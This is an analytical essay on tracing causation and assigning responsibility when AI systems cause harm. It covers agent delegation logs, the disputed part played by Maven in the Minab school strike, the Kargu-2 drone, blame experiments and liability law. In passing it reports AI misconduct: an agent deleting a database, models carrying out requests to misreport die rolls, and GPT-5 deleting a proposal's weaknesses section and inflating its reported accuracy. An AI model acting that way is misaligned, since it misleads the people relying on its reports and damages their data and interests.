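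Long chains are hard to trace in full. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task passes through ten hand-offs and investigators can recover each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. They recover the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the time. On average they trace back through about six hand-offs before the first gap, and they lose the human command most often because it is at the far end. To recover the whole chain 90% of the time, they would need to recover each hand-off with a probability of about 99%.

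The chance of recovering a whole chain depends heavily on whether gaps in the records occur independently. If a single program handles all ten hand-offs and records either all of them or none, a 90% chance of recovering one means a 90% chance of recovering them all. When the agents belong to different companies, gaps are more likely to occur independently.

Better logging adds little delay, at least for single actions. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool request before it runs, typically adds 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis records the agent that made the request and its session, but only part of the chain that led to it.

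One proposed method can recover some information when the log is gone. It uses a secret key to slightly change how each agent chooses its words, so that someone with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, this assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level accuracy was only 22–24%. Even a perfect result would not show who had asked for each passage.

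### What a signed record can prove

Signed delegation records could close many of these gaps. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the signed text. Nora could sign a statement that agent A may manage her mailbox until Friday, and A could sign another that lets agent B delete newsletters. If B also had a unique name or number, investigators could tell its requests from those of other agents. Together, the records would show who authorised whom, to do what and for how long. They would have given Shambaugh a lead to the operator and would supply the missing steps behind B's call.

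They would not show why B did what it did. Nian and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for signed tokens of this kind, and note that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. Suppose B deletes the landlord's message. The records prove that B had permission to delete newsletters, but B may have mistaken the message for one because of Nora's wording, A's paraphrase of it or the "unsubscribe" link at the bottom. The records would be the same if B had kept the message, so they can't explain why B deleted it. Finding the input that led to the deletion would take B's full prompt and resampling. Permission can also be much broader than the command. At PocketOS, a perfect record of the token would have shown that the agent had authority to delete the database.

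If an operator signs a log a week after an incident, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since the signing, but not whether anyone changed it during the week before. A legal duty to keep logs has the same weakness if the operator can edit them before storing them.

### Joint behaviour with no single source

Sometimes investigators can't name a single responsible agent even when the records are complete. Suppose Nora's agent A, whose job is to shorten labels, changes "letting agent, reply by Friday" to "letting". Agent B, whose job is to delete adverts from letting agencies, then deletes everything labelled "letting", including the landlord's message. The message would have survived if either agent had acted differently, so both actions pass the but-for test. Neither agent clearly made a mistake, since each did its job and the harm came from the combination. Under Zhang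 and colleagues' definition, an investigator would have to call one of the actions an error before correcting it. If both counted as errors, the investigator would name A because it acted first.

Nian and colleagues accept that a chain doesn't fit such cases. They replace it with a network in which an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output influenced the second's actions. The investigator must then recover the relevant part of the network. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that the formula of one agent and one step can be extended to several interacting causes. Neither change produces a single culprit, nor should it be expected to.

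Agents can also get stuck in a loop where one keeps repeating an unclear instruction and the other keeps failing to carry it out. EMFA looks for these loops separately and selects the earliest step that started or sustained one. Without this part, its step accuracy on the assembled teams falls from 50.0% to 33.3%, so this part helps EMFA match the experts' labels. But the first unclear instruction might have done no harm if the second agent had asked what it meant.

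Voting is harder still for a test that changes one step at a time. Suppose three agents vote on whether to delete the landlord's message, two votes are enough, and all three vote to delete. Changing any one vote leaves a majority of two, so no vote passes the but-for test. If the agents vote in turn and the investigator also corrects every later step, as Zhang and colleagues' definition allows, the first vote becomes decisive only because it came first. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

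Nora's command passes the but-for test, even though no single vote does, if all three agents were running only because of it. Without the command, no agent would have voted and the message would have survived. This works only because the agents share a command. If three people had each sent an agent to vote on a shared mailbox, removing any one person's command would still leave two votes to delete, so no command would pass the test.

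## Military strikes in which the part played by AI is disputed

US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An AI targeting system may have recommended the building. People carried out this strike, whereas software took the last step before the harm in nearly all the incidents so far. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI system's output caused people's actions, rather than whether people caused an AI system's actions.

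Counts of the dead at Minab differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor gave 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). In March, Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported 168 dead according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but 168 children and 14 adults according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. Either AP or CNN may have confused the total with the number of children.

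The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, as Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that missed the naval base next door, which would mean the error was in the choice of target.

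### From the database to the launch

The building had once belonged to that base, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a *New York Times* report of 11 March by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, describes how a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also show that the watchtowers had gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command.

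The agency keeps such labels in a database from the 1980s that depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, adds that an analyst noticed the change at Minab and recorded it in 2019. The digital tool the analyst used was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. A former DIA analyst says in a Sky documentary that internal rules required developed targets to be rechecked every three to five years, but that staff fell far behind.

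Officers at Central Command then turned the outdated entry into coordinates. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, places this step in the second of six phases in US targeting doctrine. The commander first states the objectives. In the second phase, staff develop and rank targets, and are supposed to confirm that each target is still military instead of accepting its existing label. Staff then match weapons to the targets, the commander decides and assigns forces, the forces plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the damage.

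Several people had a chance to catch the mistake after that. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes the usual procedure for a fixed target. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Commanders can also order "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence. It is not publicly known whether anyone requested either check for the school.

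A commander approved the strike, and Navy ships fired the missiles. Just Security reports three hits on the compound, while the UN mission reports two missiles. Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit. If the ships' crews had programmed all the missiles in advance, a single approval covered them all.

Palantir's Maven Smart System may have copied the outdated label into a list of suggested targets, or displayed it to reviewers who trusted it. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan strikes. It can suggest targets, rank them and propose weapons. Maven also uses language models. Barnes and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.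 Neither account links Claude to the school.

### Four accounts of the error

Bloomberg published the most detailed claims about Maven in September, and EconoTimes summarises them. The table sets them beside three earlier accounts.

| Date and outlet | What went wrong | AI's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, *New York Times* (Barnes and colleagues) | Central Command used outdated DIA data that nobody had double-checked | Unlikely to have caused the error | Unnamed officials and others briefed on a preliminary finding |
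| 18 March, Semafor (Albergotti) | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Not to blame, and might have caught the error | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Later in 2026, *Los Angeles Times* (in The Decoder) | An analyst's note sat in a tool with no link to the target database | Not identified as a cause | Investigators' findings, as the newspaper reported them, and interviews |
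| September, Bloomberg (in EconoTimes) | The old label survived, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much | People involved in an unpublished Pentagon review |

All four accounts are compatible with an outdated military label on the school, and they disagree less about AI than the headlines suggest. The officials who spoke to the *New York Times* mainly addressed whether a machine had mistaken a school for a base. Apparently none had, because the label was correct when it was first applied. Bloomberg's sources described what happened to the label afterwards. Maven may have passed on an error it did not create, and Just Security warns that such a system may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it an air of analytical confidence.

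Albergotti goes further and writes that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong". His evidence doesn't quite support this. Much of it concerns what reviewers would normally have done, but the normal procedure failed in this strike. He also writes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven also recommended this target, which was fixed and had long been listed. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the review than Semafor's seem to have been, and they spoke six months later, but because they are anonymous, it is hard to judge whether they had a stake in blaming the software.

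The last two accounts may not be fully independent. The Decoder's summary of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation includes a reply the DIA gave to Bloomberg, which suggests the newspaper drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

If Maven did recommend the school, it isn't clear that the recommendation made a difference. The outdated label passes the but-for test, since military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. But without Maven, officers would have compiled the list from the same database and might well have included the school. In 1999, before Maven existed, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, working from outdated maps, mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

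Maven may have contributed through speed instead. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. In a hypothetical case, reviewers with 500 working hours before an attack could spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only half an hour on each of 1,000. In half an hour, they might miss a wrong label that they would have caught in five hours, even if the software made no mistake of its own. Faster preparation could also leave more time for checking, but only if commanders limited the number of targets.

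The pace of the strikes in Iran suggests that reviewers had little time to check each target. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in the first 96 hours, or nearly one a minute. They argue that AI moved faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left people fewer opportunities to verify it. This is a plausible explanation of how reviewers could have missed the school, but Woodcock and Dorsey have no evidence of how long anyone spent on that target.

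Later changes to Maven could help test part of the explanation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes since the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, although it still cannot correct the underlying database. Engineers could give the old and new versions the data that Central Command had on 27 February. If the new version flagged the school and the old one did not, the missing feature would be a possible cause. The test would not show whether a reviewer would have acted on the flag.

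### Whether the human approval settles the cause

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said at a conference on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Although this was his own assessment and not a finding of the Pentagon's review, he is very probably right. Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes, and even Bloomberg's sources did not claim that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack.

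Naming the person who approved the strike establishes who authorised it, but not what caused the error. Suppose that Nora's agent cannot delete mail by itself. It shows her a list of 200 messages labelled "advert", including the landlord's, and she clicks "delete all". Her click authorised the deletion and passes the but-for test. But she would also have clicked if the landlord's message had really been an advert. Her click deleted everything on the list, and the landlord's message was on it because it had been wrongly labelled.

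Commanders approved thousands of other strikes that week, and most did not hit a school, so approval cannot explain why this one did.

One reply is that commanders should not approve a target without checking it, because the law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the images and intelligence a targeter first receives are "just the start". On this view, someone's failure to check was a cause of the deaths, much as a gardener's failure to water flowers is a cause of their dying. There is good evidence that a check would have identified the school, which had been online for years and which Reuters found in a scan of Iranian business listings.

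This reply is convincing about responsibility, and it adds a cause that talk of a "final call" leaves out, but the other causes remain. A duty to catch errors exists because errors come from somewhere else, in this case from an outdated database and perhaps through a system that made the database look more reliable than it was.

The duty to verify also extends beyond the person who gave final approval. Just Security divides it among targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and points out that a lawyer who saw only the military label would have had no reason to object. A commander with a list of a thousand targets cannot personally look up every building. If the pace left nobody enough time to check, the people who set it had a duty to slow down or assign more reviewers. Bloomberg linked the absence of civilian-harm specialists to staff cuts, which were also a human decision.

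Two legal arguments about the strike rest on what people failed to check, so they would apply whether the building came from Maven's recommendations or from a typed list. The UN mission found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It called this failure "beyond mere negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. The White House rejected the findings. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake based on old data would probably fall short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, because nobody appeared to know that the building was a school. It suggested dereliction of duty under US military law, which requires only that a particular person neglected a known duty.

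### What publication would and would not resolve

The Pentagon has probably known much more than the public since the spring. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to the CNN report. An official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further examination. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold publication until after the midterm elections. Five days later, in an exchange posted by Rupar (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said an investigation was still going on. The elections took place in November, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Shalev reports that the UN mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

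Much of the uncertainty about Minab is therefore due to secrecy. The Pentagon should be able to establish who approved the target, when someone last reviewed the database entry and whether anyone ordered vetting. If Maven kept a log, it might also show what the program recommended, which images a reviewer opened and for how long. These records could rule out some of the accounts. For example, a log showing that Maven never recommended the site would contradict the central claim of Bloomberg's sources.

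Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI makes it harder to trace what information was available or ignored, because it spreads that information across many systems. That may be true of the reasoning inside a language model. For the rest of the chain, software could make tracing easier, depending on what its designers chose to log. A program can record every screen a reviewer opens, whereas a conversation between two officers may leave no record.

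Even full publication would only partly settle whether staff relied too much on Maven. The claim that they did implies that they would have looked harder without its recommendation. Engineers can rerun Maven with a corrected label, but they cannot repeat a reviewer's original decision without the recommendation. The reviewer's own account would be weak evidence, because that person now knows the building was a school and has strong reasons to prefer one explanation.

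Researchers could come closer by giving the same target file to many other officers, telling half of them that Maven had recommended the target, and counting how many in each half checked for civilian use. If far fewer officers checked in the half told about Maven, that would show that such recommendations make people less careful in general. Like reruns of an agent, the experiment would not establish what the reviewer of the Minab target would have done that night.

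Even with the records, experts could disagree about which failure was the main cause. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but another expert could accept the same facts and blame the DIA's database first.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Nobody seriously doubts that people decided to fire at the building in Minab. In an earlier case from Libya's civil war, outsiders could not even establish whether a person had chosen the target.

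The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported that in 2020 drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

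Many news outlets reported this as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone. The Panel described how the weapons were programmed, but it did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or anyone who had died in one. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon hit the convoys, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone that a person was steering.

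STM had advertised both a manual and an autonomous mode for the drone. Its chief executive said in 2021 that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the statement is ambiguous, because an operator might press a button to confirm one particular truck or to let the drone attack whatever it recognised as a truck.

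Outsiders had little evidence to check any of this against. Wreckage can identify a drone's model, but a Kargu-2 leaves similar wreckage in either mode, and a witness would see it dive in both. The drone's settings and any log at the control station would have helped, but the people who had used the drone held these records. They had little reason to share them, since the Panel treated the drone's delivery to Libya as a breach of the embargo.

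As at Minab, the obstacle so far is that one side has the evidence and does not publish it. A control-station log could show whether an operator had selected a target or had only sent the drone into an area. Even in the second case, a person would have launched the drone towards retreating troops, and the launch would be a but-for cause of whatever it hit. The Libyan evidence is too thin to help philosophers decide whether greater autonomy would leave nobody responsible.

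The operator may never have had some of the evidence. If a Kargu-2 did attack without a data connection, the images it used to pick its target did not reach the operator at the time, and the explosion probably destroyed any copy on board. The operator could then hand over every file and still be unable to explain why the drone hit one truck rather than another.

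## Experiments on whom people see as the cause

A court or the public may have to judge what caused a result even when evidence is missing, as with the Kargu-2. With better evidence, they would still have to choose which causes to name.

Carro and Lagnado review research on whom or what people see as the cause when everyone involved is human. In this research, people favour the cause closest to the outcome, though hardly at all if an earlier person broke a norm and the later one did not. They also favour deliberate acts over natural events, and they rate people as more of a cause if those people intended the harm or could have foreseen it. When one person tells another to do something harmful, they generally see the one who did it as the main cause.

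These tendencies can conflict when a person commands an AI agent. The agent acts last, but the person may be the only one with a recognisable intention. Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments to find out which contribution people consider more important.

### Whether the person ordered the hacking

Carro and Lagnado recruited British and American adults online, 50 for the first study and about 160 for each of the others. Participants in the first study read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses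 would have been without each one's contribution. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 for causing the losses and 78.4 for blame, compared with 42.2 and 45 for Brown.

Participants read that Brown's request triggered the hack and that the AI chose the method, so unlike Shambaugh, they had nothing to investigate. Their ratings show how jurors or voters might weigh two known contributions, but can't show whether a command contributed to a result in a real case.

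The second study used the three degrees of delegation. When Brown told the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, participants rated him 82 as a cause and the AI 62.2. If both had been human, the one who carried out the order would usually have scored higher. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to refuse. But the wording may explain part of the change, because this version calls Brown "a malicious user" and the others call him "a user".

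When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though they thought the losses were about equally unlikely without him and without the AI. They were therefore not simply applying the but-for test. In everyday use, "cause" seems to include intention and wrongdoing, which that test leaves out. The missing evidence in the Rathbun case would therefore matter a great deal to a jury. Jurors would probably see the operator as the main cause if the operator ordered the attack, but probably not if the operator only wrote "respond how you want".

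### When the AI also chooses the goal

In the high-autonomy version, Brown tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI decides to get money without a command from him. Participants rated the AI 78.1 as a cause and Brown 48, compared with 79.5 and 50.9 when Brown had asked for money. Neither difference was significant, and Brown's average blame hardly changed (49.7 and 49.4).

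This suggests that people care mainly about who chose the harmful act. If the AI chose it, they seem to care little about who chose the goal. If so, jurors would judge the user of a fully autonomous system much as they would judge someone who gave a vague command, and would still see the user as a partial cause.

This result calls for caution because each version had only about 55 participants, so the experiment could have missed a real drop of ten points. Also, the AI's "own" goal was to get money, which Brown had just said he wanted, so some participants may have thought the AI was acting on what he had said. Carro and Lagnado included the conversation because without it participants would have had no human contribution to rate. No participant in these studies judged a person who had only switched an agent on.

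### Changing the cast

The other three studies kept the bank and changed who was involved. The table gives the average ratings as a cause from all five.

| Story | Person | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking (first study) | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| The same, with the campaign mentioned (second study) | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| Person orders hacking | 82 | 62.2 | |
| AI chooses goal and means | 48 | 78.1 | |
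| AI orders hacking, person does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| Person orders hacking, developer had ignored a warning | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Person asks for money, developer had skipped safety tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Person orders hacking, AI described as two parts | 88.7 | Language model 51.8, agentic tool 56.7 | |
| Person asks for money, AI described as two parts | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, agentic tool 78.4 | |

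When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants rated the human higher whether he ordered the hack or carried it out. They also rated the same vague request differently depending on who made it. Brown, the human, scored 50.9 for asking the AI to make money, while the AI scored 27.4 for asking him. This difference need not reflect a prejudice in favour of machines. An AI system exists to carry out requests, whereas a man can ignore a chatbot that tells him to make money, so Brown's request does more to bring about the result.

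Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people judge humans more harshly than machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, and found that people blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In studies that Carro and Lagnado cite, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, but blamed a robot less than a human for the same farming decision. People may also hold a machine responsible without seeing it as independent. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy's *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) compared car warning systems and found that participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system if the system used AI. The bank ratings are therefore a poor guide to how people would judge a missile strike or a deleted mailbox.

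The fourth study added the company that had developed the AI. Participants rated the developer about as high as Brown when he ordered the hacking, and about as high as the AI when he did not. Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence made people see the user as less of a cause, because Brown's rating for the vague request fell from 50.9 to 38.1. But the 50.9 comes from a story that mentions his political campaign, which the developer story leaves out. In the first study, which also left out the campaign, he scored 42.2, and compared with that score the developer made little difference. The developer story also had Brown go shopping while the AI worked, which might have raised his rating and hidden a real effect.

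The fifth study has a clearer result. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. Brown typed the same vague request and the same accounts were hacked, but his rating was only 25.0, well below even the 42.2. Participants also rated the tool higher than the model, although the model had made the plan, which fits the usual tendency to see whoever acts last as the cause. A lawyer defending a user might therefore benefit from describing the agent as a collection of parts, without disputing any facts.

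Carro and Lagnado say their findings run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants kept assigning a large causal role to humans. The findings are evidence about how people will respond when an autonomous system causes harm, but they don't show that those who are blamed meet the conditions for being responsible.

### When fault has to add up to 100%

A juror may have to divide legal fault, which differs from rating each cause on a separate scale. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 American graduates that an act counts as legal fault only if it was careless, passes the but-for test and made this kind of harm foreseeable. They then had each participant read two of four stories and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

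One of the stories resembles the PocketOS deletion. A restaurant owner shares a server with a neighbour who sells electronics. The restaurant owner gives an agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the neighbour's data. The agent finds the server full, assumes old orders no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the orders belong to the neighbour, who loses $100,000 after ignoring two emails recommending backups.

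Only 37% of the answers to this story gave the AI any fault, and across all the stories 36% of participants blamed it at least once. These results differ sharply from those for the bank hack, but the two are compatible because someone can think that an AI was the main cause of a loss and still doubt that a machine can be careless. Participants here also had to divide a fixed total, so giving more fault to one party meant giving less to another, whereas the bank participants could have given everyone 100.

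Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had first given the same answers about a leaked manuscript, but they dealt with the AI's 15% of the fault in different ways.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
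| Participant 167, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Participant 099, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant 033, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

When the AI was excluded, participant 167 moved its whole share to the company. Participant 099 scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion, so the victim's 10% became 10 × 100/85, or about 12%. Participant 033 lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. Among the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or the user, and 27% gave one of them a larger share than proportional scaling would. There was no control group, so some of these shifts may be ordinary inconsistency. But if real jurors behave like participant 033, a victim could lose compensation because the law excludes the AI from the verdict, even though there was no new evidence about who caused the harm.

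Participants also learned how a victim's share of fault affects compensation. They seldom changed an answer enough to cross a legal threshold. But one participant, who had just read that victims at 50% fault receive nothing, lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Jurors' explanations, like the agents' confessions, can omit the reason an outcome changed.

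Blame may still be useful to investigators. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that an AI system cannot be responsible, but treat public blame of it as a sign of what went wrong. For example, complaints that nobody knows how a system works suggest poor transparency, and complaints that nobody could overrule it suggest that people had lost control. This seems a reasonable way to decide where to look. But treating the amount of blame as a measurement would be a mistake, given how far Brown's rating fell when the story described the same AI as two parts.

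### Getting a result without asking for it

People judged Brown more leniently when he did not mention the hacking. Someone who expects such leniency has a reason to keep commands vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people give vague commands for this reason.

Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. The first study had 597 participants, who had no choice about delegating. The second had 801, and those offered a program could decline it. The two studies gave nearly the same results.

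| Way of reporting | What a person had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Giving the program rules | Write a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| Giving the program examples | Choose a set of examples that included false reports | About 50% |
| Giving the program a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

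Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing themselves that way, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference, and the program produces the false numbers. With the dial turned fully towards profit, the program reported ten sixes, worth 60 cents, when the true rolls were worth 35.

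The dial setting fixed the total that the program would report, and only the choice of which rolls to change was random. A participant who set the dial to maximum profit therefore caused the false total as surely as one who wrote a rule for every face of the die. But the vague command hid the participant's intention, because someone who only set a goal can claim not to have known that the program would lie.

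The dial probably exaggerates the dishonesty somewhat. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who left it near the middle counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty by the reported numbers instead.

About half of those who could delegate did so, whether the program took rules, examples or a goal, so people did not take every opportunity to be vague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, which leaves room for hints. By their own account, only about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. One participant, quoted in Scientific American, told the AI to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Outside readers classed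 40% of the instructions as dishonest. An investigator who has the exact words of a command may therefore still disagree with its writer about what it asked for.

Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. The four language models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in a similar task about reporting income for tax. These rates may not hold for current systems, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and an explicit prohibition at the end of the user's message greatly reduced their cheating. If an agent complies more often than a person would, the command raises the chance of the result by more, which strengthens the case for calling the command a cause.

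Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more prosocial in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People can also use human delegates to act selfishly. In an earlier experiment that the same paper describes, people who could choose a human to divide money for them tended to choose those who would give the least away.

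Vague commands can also produce dishonest results that the user never wanted. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 received an ambiguous instruction to ensure that a proposal was accepted. It could have improved the grammar and style, but it deleted the section on weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. A user who hoped for invented results and one who would be appalled by them could have typed the same instruction, and the agent's log would be the same for both. Their later actions, such as reading the altered proposal and submitting it anyway, might make their intentions clearer.

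## Laws that presume the link or rule out the excuse of autonomy

Legislators have tried two ways to make it easier to sue over harm from an AI system. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law lets courts presume some causal links unless the defendant disproves them. California has banned defendants from using the excuse that an AI system acted by itself.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a property company gives an AI agent access to its contracts and tells it to cut running costs by 10%. The agent cancels the service contract for one building's fire alarm. Seven months later a fire breaks out, the alarm doesn't go off, and a tenant, Daniel, is burned. He sues the company for negligence, arguing that it should have told the agent to leave safety contracts alone.

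Daniel has to show that this carelessness was both a factual cause of his injury, usually under the but-for test, and a legal cause, meaning the connection was close enough for liability. Even then, he can lose if somebody's later act counts as an intervening cause.

The command passes the but-for test, because the agent would not have touched the contract without it. But setting a savings target isn't careless. Daniel's complaint is that the command lacked an exception, so he has to show that the agent would have kept the contract if the command had included one. To test that, he would have to rerun the agent with both versions of the command, but he has neither the log nor the full prompt.

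If Daniel obtained reruns, they could help him considerably, even though they can't settle what would have happened on one occasion. Suppose the agent cancels the contract in 60% of runs under the original command and 5% under a command with the exception. Out of every 60 cancellations under the original command, at most 5 would also have happened with the exception, so it would have prevented at least 55, or 92%. That exceeds "more likely than not", the usual standard in English and American civil courts. If the exception lowered the rate only to 40%, it might have prevented as few as 20 cancellations in 60, and the reruns alone would not prove Daniel's point.

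He must then link the cancellation to his burns, which requires an alarm engineer rather than an AI expert. If the next service was not due until after the fire, the cancellation made no difference.

Legal cause depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. Yao points out that users can't predict an agent's steps and developers can't predict a model's particular errors. Daniel could reply that the company only needed to foresee the general risk that an agent with a savings target might cancel something important. Yao accepts that this broader foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide fault among several parties.

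An intervening act is most likely to break the chain of causation if it was free, deliberate and hard to foresee. If a caretaker received the cancellation notice and ignored it, a court would probably call that foreseeable carelessness and still hold the company liable. Arson is a harder case, although people install fire alarms partly because some fires are deliberate. The company might also argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain. An analysis written for the California Legislature warned that defendants might similarly argue that a system's independence absolves them.

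The weakest part of Daniel's case is the claim that the missing exception caused the cancellation. The European Commission noted the same problem in 2022, writing that victims may find it excessively difficult to prove that a particular input caused a particular output.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives Daniel a claim that does not depend on the command. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and software now counts as a product. Daniel could sue the agent's maker instead of the property company. He would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an agent.

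A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Daniel might argue that a building-management agent should ask before it cancels fire protection. The maker could not simply answer that nobody expected the cancellation. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product causes.

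Once Daniel has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present technical evidence in a form that Daniel can understand. If he still can't prove his case, several presumptions may help him.

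| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
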